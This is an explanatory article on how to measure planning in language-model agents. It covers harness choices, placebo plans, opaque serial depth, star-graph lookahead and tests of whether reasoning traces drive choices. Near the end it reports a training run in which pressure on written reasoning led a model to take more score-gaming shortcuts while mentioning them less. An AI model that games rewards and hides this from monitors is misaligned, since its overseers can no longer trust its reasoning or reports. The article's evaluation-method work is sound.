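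Effort affects scores far more under the Standard harness, where they range from 17.5% to 62.7%, than under the Provider Adapter, where they stay within about three points of each other. Perhaps extra thinking mostly makes up for what the model has forgotten. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol spent much longer on each action when it had lost its earlier reasoning than when it could keep it.

The gap is still 61.5 points in the row for no reasoning effort, even though there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. This suggests that keeping the rest of the conversation matters a great deal, but ARC Prize didn't test retained reasoning and compaction separately.

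#### The argument over minimal harnesses

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles a game nobody prepared it for, but a harness can contain a lot of human preparation. To demonstrate the extreme case, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In the terms used above, this is an L0 scaffold, since it leaves the model nothing to decide.

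Less blatant help doesn't carry over well to new games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also argues that a common interface makes comparisons between companies fair, and that good general ideas will be built into the models anyway, as written reasoning was.

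OpenAI replied that no benchmark measures a model alone, and that a generic harness is also a choice. OpenAI's models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and customers use them that way. On this view, the same interface can disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the two settings are general features that contain no information about the games.

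François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that are available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

The Provider Adapter seems the better choice for a planning test, because it adds no plan of its own and preserves only plans the model made. A low score under the Standard harness is harder to interpret, because a model that plans well may still write the wrong things in its notes. The Standard harness is useful for testing whether a model can manage its own memory.

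Another problem is that a model can write a program to do the search if the harness lets it run code. In a harness called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra write programs for individual games, including one that solved mazes and another that modelled moving patrols. The model deserves credit for writing the maze solver, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model itself can look ahead has to remove the model's ability to run code.

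#### Keeping a plan or remembering the rules

The Provider Adapter preserves both GPT-6 Astra's plans and what the model has learned about the game. In one game, the model's notes recorded a rule (which cell on the screen operates which control) and a plan (an ordered list of parts to extend and shorten). The results therefore don't establish that the model could plan all along and only needed to keep its plans.

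Forgetting either the controls or the plan would lower the score. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, and an agent that remembers the rules can match it. An agent that has forgotten what the controls do may need another 20 actions to relearn them, so it scores 25% even if it then plans perfectly. An agent that remembers the controls but loses its plan halfway through could wander for 20 extra actions and get the same score.

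An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving the agent the full rules in every prompt. The agent would then have no rules to rediscover, so any remaining gap between the harnesses would have to come from losing plans or losing track of the game. Alternatively, the evaluator could copy a run just before the harness discards the history, then continue each copy with different notes: rules and plan, rules only, plan only, or neither. If the agent did as well with only the rules as with both, it could evidently make a new plan when it needed one.

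*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, though it doesn't separate rules from plans. The researchers copied runs in four environments just after the agent's context was first replaced, and changed only the saved notes. Blank notes lowered success by 14.1 points on average, and notes of similar length from another task in the same environment lowered it by 11.5 points. Text of the right length and style made up for little of the loss, so the content of the notes mattered.

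### Placebo plans

The same idea can improve a supplied-plan test. Adding a plan also makes the prompt longer and more structured, and may remind the agent to be careful. A placebo plan keeps these effects but leaves out the useful advice. Mehta and Datta recommend such controls because the difference they measured inside Llama-3.1-70B could have come from the plan's length or position rather than its content.

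#### A content-free plan of equal length

In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics processors. A model studies the current program and writes a plan, then a model writes the new version. The researchers replaced the plan with a "DummyPlan" of the same length and format that recommended only routine reviews and general good practice.

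They also froze the programs at each stage and tested every kind of plan on the same frozen versions. Otherwise, a small early difference could have grown over many rewrites and hidden the effect of the plan.

The DummyPlan mainly hurt the two weaker models. The two stronger ones did about as well with it, so they seem to have relied little on the plan's content. In a separate test that kept prompt length fixed, plans written by stronger models helped weaker ones more than the weaker models' own plans did.

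However, the DummyPlan does include some content, namely the claims that checks found no catastrophic failures and that no part of the program stands out as slow. These claims might mislead a weak model and make it do worse. A safer placebo would make no claims about the task.

Completely irrelevant text avoids that problem but is easier for an agent to recognize and ignore. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave three coding models a passage about cooking dumplings and a cat on a sofa in place of useful notes from earlier tasks. Their success rates fell by 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points, all within sampling error. Extra text by itself didn't help, although the passage differed in length from the notes it replaced.

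#### A shuffled plan

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares agents given an intact plan, a shuffled plan or no added plan on 23 retail customer-service tasks, using four models. The shuffled plan keeps the length and vocabulary of the intact one. The success rate was 7.2 points higher with the intact plan than with the shuffled one (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). It was 1.9 points higher with the shuffled plan than with no added plan, but the interval was −3.5 to 7.1, so the shuffled plan may have had no effect.

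This is some of the most direct evidence that the plan in a scaffold contributes to a score, and the effect is modest. The effect may understate the plan's value. If only the order of the steps changes, the agent still learns which steps the task needs and may be able to put them back in order. Shuffling is therefore best for testing whether order matters. It would be no use in the courier task, where the whole plan is one decision.

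#### A plan from another task

A plan for another task looks natural and has the right length, style and level of detail, but an agent may follow it. If the evaluator gives the courier the corridor that was right on a different map, it will be right on this one only one time in three. A courier who follows that advice will do worse than one who receives none, so the result measures obedience as well as the value of a plan.

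Suppose we run the old model 300 times with each kind of sentence in its prompt, and it always follows a sentence that names a corridor.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Deliveries in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| Content-free, such as "one of these corridors leads to the depot" | 210 |
| Corridor from another map | 80 |
| Right corridor | 240 |

The content-free sentence accounts for 30 of the 60 deliveries that the evaluator would attribute to the plan without a placebo, perhaps because it makes the courier look at the map more carefully. This difference of 30 is a little more than chance would normally produce, since the 95% margin of error is about 23. The log of first corridors shows whether the sentence improved the courier's choices or its walking.

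The 80 deliveries show that the courier follows a plan even when the map contradicts it. If the courier had ignored the wrong corridor and chosen for itself, it would have made roughly 180 to 210 deliveries.

#### When a real plan seems to do nothing

*The Default Trap* (2026) argues against judging a plan only by removing it, because removing even a good plan changes nothing if the agent would have done the same thing without it. In its retail and airline tests, a single sentence stating a priority shifted agents' choices by 87 to 100 percentage points, so the agents were very responsive to instructions. But removing a plan that matched their usual behaviour would have changed little. Neutral guidance also shifted their choices, which is another reason to include a placebo.

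The old model already chooses the right corridor on about 225 of 300 maps, so a supplied plan can improve its choice on only the other 75. An evaluator who looks at those maps alone should rerun them with the right plan and, separately, with the content-free sentence, then compare the two results. Comparing the plan's result with the original failures would overstate its effect, because some of the wrong choices were unlucky guesses that the courier would get right on a second try.

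## Remove the written reasoning to see what the weights can do

Varying the scaffold shows which decisions a model makes, but the model may still do all the planning in its written reasoning, for example in two pages of text before it names a corridor. To find out how much planning the weights can do alone, an evaluator makes the model answer without writing any reasoning first. This is fairly easy for a puzzle with a one-word answer, but much harder for a long agent task, because an agent has many other places to write things down.

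### Why writing adds computation

In a forward pass, information moves through the layers in one direction, so a result computed in layer 40 is available to layer 41 but not to layer 10. If the model writes the result down, the next forward pass takes it in as input, and every layer can build on it.

Suppose a network has 60 layers and needs five of them to follow a corridor for one move. It can follow all three corridors at once, since each layer works on many parts of the map in parallel, but it runs out of layers after 12 moves. If the corridors differ only at move 20, it has to guess. If it could write down the position it had reached in each corridor after 12 moves, later passes could continue from there.

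Instead of going one move at a time, though, a network could work out in parallel where every stretch of two moves leads, then join those into stretches of four, eight, 16 and 32. Five rounds would cover the whole corridor. The number of layers a network needs therefore depends on the method it has learned as well as the task's lookahead depth.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth as a measure of how much a model can work out between written steps. It is the length of the longest chain of operations, each needing the result of the one before, that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as a written token. Each operation is a simple one on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because two pairs can be added at the same time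 and then their sums added together. Adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the researchers calculated an upper limit of 11,662 sequential operations at the longest prompt the model accepts. The limit for the 1B version is 4,490, so about 27 times as many parameters raises the limit only 2.6 times. Doubling the length of the prompt adds 20 operations to the larger model's limit, but writing one more token adds another forward pass, which can be more than 11,000 operations.

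Brown-Cohen and colleagues also connect depth to planning. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard class of planning problems in which actions have partly random results. This suggests that a network would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. But the theory concerns problems that grow without limit, so an evaluator can't use it to work out whether 20 moves is too many for a particular model.

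Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set a more specific rule for what counts as readable. Roughly, a model must have learned to produce its tokens by imitating text or other material that people understand, and its developer must not have added new kinds of output or repurposed the old ones. For a standard model with L layers, a width of d numbers per layer and a prompt of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

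L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with the logarithms rounded up.

A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a prompt of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the prompt length would add 60 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers would double it. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by this measure. An agent that stores notes, summarizes its history or exchanges messages with other agents has the same depth as a single forward pass if it does all this in text.

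The measure describes how much unwritten reasoning a model has room for, which may differ from how much it does. Developers can train a model to do in one pass what used to take several written steps, without changing its depth. A high figure can also mislead. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their definition, because the model's long chains do very little computing.

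Some newer designs can greatly increase a model's depth. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so its depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. A model that passes its internal state from step to step without turning it into words multiplies its depth by the number of steps. Fortune (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a looped design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that, within that limit, Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that two models have similar depth just because written reasoning is off in both.

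### Star graphs

The star graphs that Xu and colleagues used test how far ahead a model can look without written reasoning. Each graph has k branches of m nodes extending from a central source, and the target is the last node of a random branch. The researchers number the nodes at random, list the links in random order, and ask the model for the first node on the path from the source to the target.

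Here is a graph with three branches of three nodes:

8–5, 4–6, 1–9, 4–2, 3–10, 4–7, 2–8, 7–1, 6–3

The source is 4, with neighbours 2, 6 and 7, and the target is 5. Node 5 is linked to 8, 8 to 2, and 2 to the source, so the answer is 2. All the branches have the same length, and the node numbers and the order of the list give no clue, so a model that doesn't connect the target to the source can only pick one of the k neighbours at random, with a 1/k chance of being right. The researchers left out branches of two nodes because the answer would then be the node listed next to the target.

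Since chance depends on the number of branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

This is the correction for guessing used earlier for the courier's choices. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model "reached" a depth if it beat chance at a significance level of 1 in 100,000 with at least one number of branches. A model that only guesses is very unlikely to pass this test, but a model with little skill can. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, 26 right answers are enough.

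GPT-5.4 needed three solved examples in the prompt to reach its depth of seven. With instructions alone it reached five. Its average skill fell steadily on the way:

| Depth | Instructions only | With three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.09 | Above chance |
| 8 | −0.02 | At chance |

Graph size didn't explain the failures. GPT-4o did well on a graph with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes in total) but failed on one with two branches of six (13 in total).

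The researchers also trained models on the task. Each training run used graphs of a single depth and gave only the right answer, without the steps. A transformer (the standard design for language models) with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved graphs of depth three but failed at four. The researchers also fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further. Qwen 2.5-7B then solved graphs up to depth three, Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B up to four, and Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o up to five. No model beat chance after training at depth six.

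### Failing to find a method and being unable to run it

Most of the evidence suggests that these ceilings reflect a limit on the methods the networks can discover in training, rather than on what they can compute. Models trained on graphs of six, seven or eight steps stayed at chance, but models trained on five steps or fewer beat chance on deeper graphs, up to eight steps, without further training.

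The pattern of successes also fits this explanation. At depth five, Qwen 3-32B was almost perfect after training on graphs with four or five branches but stayed at chance with two or three. A graph with two branches can't need more computation than one with five, so the model must have failed to learn the method when trained on fewer branches. Adding layers didn't help the small transformer, which failed at depth four with 8, 16 and 32 layers.

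The cause is probably that training doesn't reward partial progress. A model that can trace four steps of a six-step branch names the right node no more often than one that guesses, so training gives it no signal to learn the other two steps. The models first learned to name any neighbour of the source, then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or memorized the training graphs.

Training on a mixture of shallow and deep graphs, known as a curriculum, removes this obstacle, because a model can learn a short version of the method and then extend it. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained this way were almost perfect at looking ahead at least 15 steps in a single pass. It also helps to teach a model to write out the path and then remove the written steps one by one. Xu and colleagues' small transformer reached a depth of six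 this way on graphs with two branches. It still failed at depth four with three or more branches, where it may have reached a real limit on its capacity.

The models that used writing to solve 20-step graphs, the deepest the researchers tried, had learned to trace the path backwards from the target before answering. The large ones needed only about 20 training updates. However, the training taught the models the method as well as giving them room to write. The result therefore shows that the task is easy for a model that knows what to do, but it doesn't show how far ahead an untaught model would get by writing.

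The ceilings for trained models may also be too low. GPT-4o trained on only 100 graphs at each setting and the 32B models on 2,000. The researchers think more data wouldn't help much, because performance fell from perfect to chance when depth increased by one step, but they couldn't test this on the largest models.

If a model fails without written reasoning, an evaluator should therefore report only that it didn't plan with that prompt and training, because showing that it can't plan would take much more evidence.

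### Mathematics without working, and the effect of filler

Star graphs are artificial, but models can also do a fair amount of ordinary mathematics without writing out their reasoning. In a December 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to immediately answer 907 mostly easy problems from school competitions. It got 45% right, compared with about 91% when it could reason in writing.

The model's score rose to 51% when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 after the problem. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin text and repeated copies of the problem worked about as well. Calling the filler a distraction made no difference, which is evidence that the model wasn't just responding to an encouraging prompt. With the problem repeated five times, the model solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes.

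Filler can't lengthen the chain of computation much because, as explained earlier, a longer prompt adds very little depth. But the network processes the extra tokens in parallel, so it can do more computations at once, which seems to help particularly with arithmetic. Written reasoning raised the score by about 45 points and filler by 6, so most of the benefit of a reasoning trace on these problems came from something other than the extra tokens.

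These scores may already be out of date. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra looked able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". That was a first impression, not a measurement, but it is a reason to rerun the test on each new model.

### Agents have other places to think

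Switching off an agent's reasoning trace may only move its deliberation somewhere else. A courier that can't write a trace could explain its choice in its visible reply or in a "reason" field attached to each move. It could also leave comments in a program or notes in a file. If it has a tool for inspecting one square of the map at a time, it could follow a corridor with 20 calls without writing any explanation.

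*RECAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o in two versions of the same loop, one that writes a thought before each action and one that only acts.

| Task | Steps needed | Success with thoughts | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 4–25 | 84% | 74% |
| Robotouille, each action finishes at once | 10–57 | 38% | 31% |
| Robotouille, some actions take time | 21–82 | 24% | 8% |
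| FEVER (checking claims) | 1–10 | 63.5% | 58.5% |

Robotouille is a simulated kitchen. When cooking takes time, an agent does better if it puts the food on first and chops while it waits, so it makes sense that written reasoning would help most on those tasks. With 100 runs for each result, chance wouldn't normally produce the 16-point gap, but it could produce the 7-point one. However, the tasks with cooking time are also the longest, and the written thoughts stay in the agent's history, so the agent may have used them to keep track of what it had done rather than to look ahead.

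ReCAP is a scaffold that makes the model write a list of subtasks, attempt the first and then revise the rest. A "no think" version, which left out the thinking but kept the lists, made a cheeseburger in 60% of runs, compared with 80% for the full version. All the percentages in this test are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 runs for each version, so the gap could easily be chance. When the researchers instead allowed only three levels of subtasks, success fell to 10%, and with two levels it fell to zero. Much of the planning was evidently in the lists, so someone who knew only the "no think" label might have wrongly credited that planning to the weights.

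The environment can also hold the results of earlier reasoning. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted the past reasoning of an agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, as it worked, but kept its actions and observations. The agent could still reason at each step, so this tests whether it needed its old reasoning, not whether it could plan without any.

The effect of deleting an agent's written reasoning depended on where the information it needed was stored. In one test, researchers stopped an office task partway and varied which parts of its past reasoning the agent could see when it continued. The agent scored 0.87 out of 1 with all its reasoning or only the latest piece, 0.76 with all but the latest piece, and 0.67 with none. These scores are noisy, since deleting all the reasoning gave 0.81 in a similar test. In one case, the agent had already saved the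 relevant code to disk, and deleting its reasoning did not change its score.

However, an agent that loses its reasoning may do extra work to reach the same score. After the code was on disk, the agent whose reasoning had been cleared wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning as the one that kept it. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, the agent ran another command in all nine trials and got the same error again. It could recover what it had lost because it could still write new reasoning and run commands.

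In a no-trace test, the timing of the decision matters. At the start of a task, the environment contains nothing the agent has worked out. An hour later, its plan may be spread across file names, half-written functions and the order of its earlier actions. An evaluator who removed the trace only from that point on would learn very little about what the weights can plan.

An agent can also do worse without written reasoning for reasons unrelated to planning. A model trained to write before it answers may handle an unfamiliar format badly. Xu and colleagues had to leave Qwen 2.5-7B out of their untrained tests because it kept explaining its reasoning after being told not to. GPT-5.4 reached two steps deeper when given three solved examples, even though they contained no information about the graph it was tested on. More reasoning effort doesn't always raise scores either. Under the Standard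 harness, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

### Run the courier without a trace

A clean no-trace run needs several precautions:

1. Switch off reasoning, then check the number of tokens the model produced, including any it doesn't display. Let the scaffold write the fixed opening of the reply, so that the model's first token is its answer.
2. Offer a fixed list of actions with no free text. Remove comment fields, notes and messages to other agents.
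3. Put all the information in the prompt and remove the tools for looking things up, so that a series of look-ups can't replace a trace.
4. Score the first choice that can't be undone, before the environment has stored any of the agent's work.
5. Include a few solved examples from other maps, with immediate answers, so that the model knows what to do.
6. Add an easy version that needs almost no lookahead. If the score falls there too, the format is part of the problem.
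7. Add a version with a few hundred tokens of filler. Very long filler can lower the score.
8. Count the replies that break the rules and report them separately. A model may break them most often on the hardest maps, so dropping those replies would make it look better than it is.
9. Find out, if possible, whether the model loops through its layers or carries internal state from one step to the next.

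The movable wall from the earlier design makes the easy version simple to build. Suppose a model chooses a corridor in 300 runs under each condition, with the sign right in a random third of them:

| Right choices in 300 runs | Wall at move 1 | Wall at move 5 | Wall at move 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reasoning trace | 300 | 285 | 225 |
| Immediate answer | 294 | 210 | 105 |
| Immediate answer after filler | 294 | 219 | 108 |

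The model can cope with the format, since its accuracy hardly drops without written reasoning when the wall is at move 1. With the wall at move 5, it gets 70% right without writing, which means it works out the route in about 55% of runs after correcting for guessing. With the wall at move 20, its 105 right choices are what guessing would produce. The small gains from filler are within sampling error.

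The evaluator can conclude from these results that the model looks a few moves ahead without writing and much further when it can write. The fall from 225 to 105 doesn't show that the model could never look 20 moves ahead without writing, because different examples, or training with the wall at varied distances, might bring out a method it didn't find by itself. The fall also doesn't show that the written steps led to the choice, which requires a different test.

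If the immediate answers had stayed at 225, the model might have been planning within its forward passes, or the map might have contained a shortcut that made looking ahead unnecessary. The blank map described earlier would help to tell these apart. The model might also have written its reasoning somewhere the evaluator forgot to block, and reading a sample of the raw replies would help to check for this.

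Later decisions need a different set-up. If the corridor has a second fork at move 15, the evaluator can stop the run just before it, make two copies, and remove the earlier reasoning from both. One copy must name a turn at once, and the other may write out its reasoning first. Both start from the same position with the same record of moves, so a difference in their choices can't come from how well the courier handled the first 14 moves.

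## Test whether the written reasoning drives the choice

A model may write out a long search and still base its choice on something else. In the no-trace example with the wall at move 5, the model usually chose the right corridor without writing anything, so on many maps its trace may have made no difference. To test how much of a trace matters, the evaluator extracts the search tree from the text, fits rival rules for how the choice follows from that tree, and then deletes parts of the trace and has the model choose again.

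*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* applies all three tests to four-in-a-row, a game where two players try to line up four pieces on a grid of 4 rows and 9 columns. A piece can go on any empty cell, unlike in Connect Four. The game probably appears less in models' training data than chess does, and psychologists have already studied how people plan in it. In a tournament, 27 models played 1,404 games. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for 13 models, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 traces.

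### Extract the search tree

A search tree records the moves a player considered and the replies to each. Suppose a trace reads, "If I take the centre, they can block on the left or the right. Or I could play the corner." The tree has two first moves, so its breadth is two. There are two replies under the centre and none under the corner. The tree's depth is two plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

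The researchers had GPT-5 turn each trace into a tree. Searching the text for coordinates would have overcounted moves, because models also use coordinates to describe the pieces already on the board. A program that did this found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a person reading the same traces found only 6.3 moves under consideration. GPT-5's trees matched 140 hand-drawn trees in depth 98.6% of the time and matched them completely 75% of the time. Mismatched trees typically differed by a single move.

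Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also won more at high reasoning effort than at medium, so the extra reasoning probably helped. But the benefit seemed to come from considering more first moves, not from looking further ahead. The maximum depth of a model's trees averaged 1.78 plies, compared with estimates of 4 to 6 for people. Once the researchers controlled for breadth, depth didn't predict which models won. With only 14 models, however, they could have missed a modest effect of depth.

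### Fit rival rules to the choices

A tree contains what a model wrote, but the model may not have used all of it to choose a move. The researchers therefore compared several rules for predicting the chosen move from the tree. Every rule scores board positions with the same kind of formula, which counts patterns such as two or three pieces that could still become four. The rules differ in how they carry scores from later positions back to the first move, a step called backup.

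The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and works backwards. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the model, and that the model will pick its own best move at each later turn. The myopic rule scores the position straight after each first move and leaves out everything deeper. Here is an example with three possible moves:

| First move | Score straight after it (myopic value) | Scores after the replies in the trace | Full-tree value |
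|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −5 and 2 | −5 |
| B | 4 | 3 and 5 | 3 |
| C | 1 | No replies written | 1 |

Move A looks best at first, but one reply to it is very damaging, so the myopic rule favours A and the full-tree rule favours B. Each rule makes a move's probability proportional to e raised to the value it assigns that move. The probability of A is 88% under the myopic rule and 0.03% under the full-tree rule. If the model plays A, that is strong evidence for the myopic rule over the full-tree rule.

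Another rule mixes the two by giving the deeper positions a weight γ between 0 and 1. Move A is then worth 6(1 − γ) − 5γ, or 6 − 11γ, and B is worth 4 − γ. The rule selects A when γ is below 0.2 and B when it is above. Fitting γ to a model's choices estimates how much the deeper positions count toward them.

The researchers fitted these rules to 13 models, after dropping one that had too few usable trees. The myopic rule fitted every model better than the full-tree rule did. When only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In earlier research on people playing this game, tree search predicted their moves better than a myopic rule did.

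A poor scoring formula could hide the value of lookahead, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a more general one. The myopic rule still fitted every model better, but γ was above zero in three of the 13 fits: 0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. The deeper lines may have had some influence on those models' choices.

The full-tree rule may also be at a disadvantage because traces follow some moves further than others. In the table, the values of A and B come from positions where the opponent has just added a piece, but the value of C doesn't. A model may follow the move it is about to play furthest, and the extra opposing piece would then make that move look worse. The original formula accounts for whose turn it is, which should correct some of this but perhaps not all.

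The myopic rule includes a kind of foresight. Its formula counts the opponent's open threes, so a player following it can block a threat by recognizing the pattern, without working out what happens next. This resembles a cached policy. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

The fits leave out turns where a model played a move its trace had not considered. The written search clearly didn't determine the choice on those turns, so an evaluator should report how often these turns occur.

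### Delete parts of the trace and let the model choose again

A rule can predict a model's choices without describing how the model makes them. For three of the models, the researchers therefore cut paragraphs out of the trace, gave the model the rest as if it had just written it, and asked it to move immediately. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the decision, so that the model couldn't just repeat it. A "branch" is all the text about one first move.

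| Edit to the trace | Moves that changed, lowest and highest of three models |
|---|---|
| Remove the final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Also remove the largest branch about a move the model didn't choose | 0.0–1.2% |
| Remove the final decision and the branch about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Then restore the paragraphs in that branch that cover only first moves | 2.5–4.5% |
| Also restore the paragraphs that cover only the opponent's replies | 2.1–3.7% |

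The written reasoning affected the choice, since removing the branch about the chosen move changed many moves. But 40 to 68% of moves stayed the same without that branch, so the model could often reach the same choice from the board and the remaining text. Once the shallow text was restored, the deeper text seems to have had almost no further effect on the choice.

This test can miss lookahead that shaped an earlier verdict. A paragraph that reads "so the centre is strongest" covers only a first move, but the model may have written it after following the centre four moves ahead. Restoring that paragraph restores the result of the lookahead without the working. The test therefore shows that the models didn't need to reread their deeper lines before answering, but they may have already used those lines to reach the verdict. An evaluator could address this by removing the verdicts too.

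Deleting a branch also removes most mentions of the move, so the model may change its choice only because the trace now barely mentions that option. Changing a finding avoids this, because the trace keeps its length and still mentions every option. Suppose an evaluator collects 300 runs of the courier task in which the wall is at move 20, the trace follows all three corridors to the end, and the courier chooses correctly. These runs could come from a courier that relies on what its trace records about the far ends, or from one that would choose the same corridor whatever it wrote.

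| Edit before the courier chooses again | Right choices if it relies on the trace | Right choices if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the final decision | 300 | 300 |
| Also remove every verdict and everything past move 5 | About 100 | 300 |
| Remove the final decision and verdicts, and swap the endings of the right corridor and a wrong one | 0 | 300 |

Real models will usually fall somewhere in between. The test should make the courier answer immediately after the edit, because if it can write more, it may check the map and correct the false ending.

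These tests require the full trace and a way to feed an edited version back to the model, which outsiders usually lack for closed models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers give qualified third parties access to the raw reasoning.

### How far the four-in-a-row result reaches

The study covers one game and mostly 2025 models with open reasoning traces. Shallow play may be enough to beat other language models at four-in-a-row, in which case a model would gain little by acting on deeper lines. Written lookahead can matter when a task requires it, as on Xu and colleagues' deeper star graphs.

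The comparison with people is also weaker than it appears. Psychologists can't observe a person's search tree, so they inferred how far ahead people plan by fitting a model to their moves. The researchers measured the depth of language models by counting the moves the models wrote down, but a language model may look further ahead than it writes.

Even if the models do ignore their deeper lines, that may be sensible. If a model updates the board correctly 80% of the time for each imagined move, it has the right position after four moves only 41% of the time. It may do better by judging the position after its first move instead. An evaluator could test this explanation by adding the correct board position after each imagined move in the trace. If the deeper lines then begin to affect the choice, the model was probably having trouble keeping track of the board.

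### Check whether the trace is a valid derivation

A trace can also lead to a right answer through steps that don't justify it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems. One problem gives facts about the manatees in a salt marsh and their organs, then asks how many organs the marsh contains. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check a trace line by line.

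The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations. They trained the main model only on valid traces, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces that accompanied right answers had no errors of form or arithmetic. The program found their mistakes, such as using the wrong quantity in a step, only by comparing the trace with the problem. A reader who checks only whether a trace makes sense by itself would miss them.

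Some of these right answers were probably luck. Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and always answering zero would score about 15%. At 23 operations, roughly 2,470 runs had no valid trace, and 750 of them (30%) still ended in the right answer. Other traces contain harmless slips, such as using a quantity that happens to equal the correct one. So the 31.6% doesn't mean that the model worked out the answer outside the written trace in nearly a third of cases.

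Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately bad traces, including one model trained on traces from unrelated problems. That model never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. A model trained to answer with no trace got 88%, so the unrelated traces seem to have contributed nothing.

Scrambled traces did help. A model trained on traces with the words in the first 30% of each put in random order got 75% right at 15 operations, though none of the traces it wrote passed the check. The model with no trace got 25% right. The scrambled part still contained the names and values, and the rest of the trace was intact, so the model could use text that a person would struggle to follow.

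A trace with no unnecessary steps can also be misleading. Models trained on iGSM usually compute only the quantities they need, but their training traces also included only those quantities. Earlier researchers took the models' behavior as evidence of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that included every quantity, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the main model.

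They also asked the main model about a different quantity in the same problem. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question. The model had evidently learned to work towards the end of the chain. But 96% of its correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps, so that habit can't fully explain how it avoids them.

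### Training can change the trace without improving the behaviour

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

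If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The run was not part of any production model's training. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

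The same thing could happen with planning. If developers reward traces that contain deep lines, a model may learn to write more of them without acting on them. The four-in-a-row researchers suggest rewarding models for using deep lookahead. That reward would have to depend on whether the deep lines affect the choice, not just on whether they appear in the trace.

### A short trace can accompany deep planning

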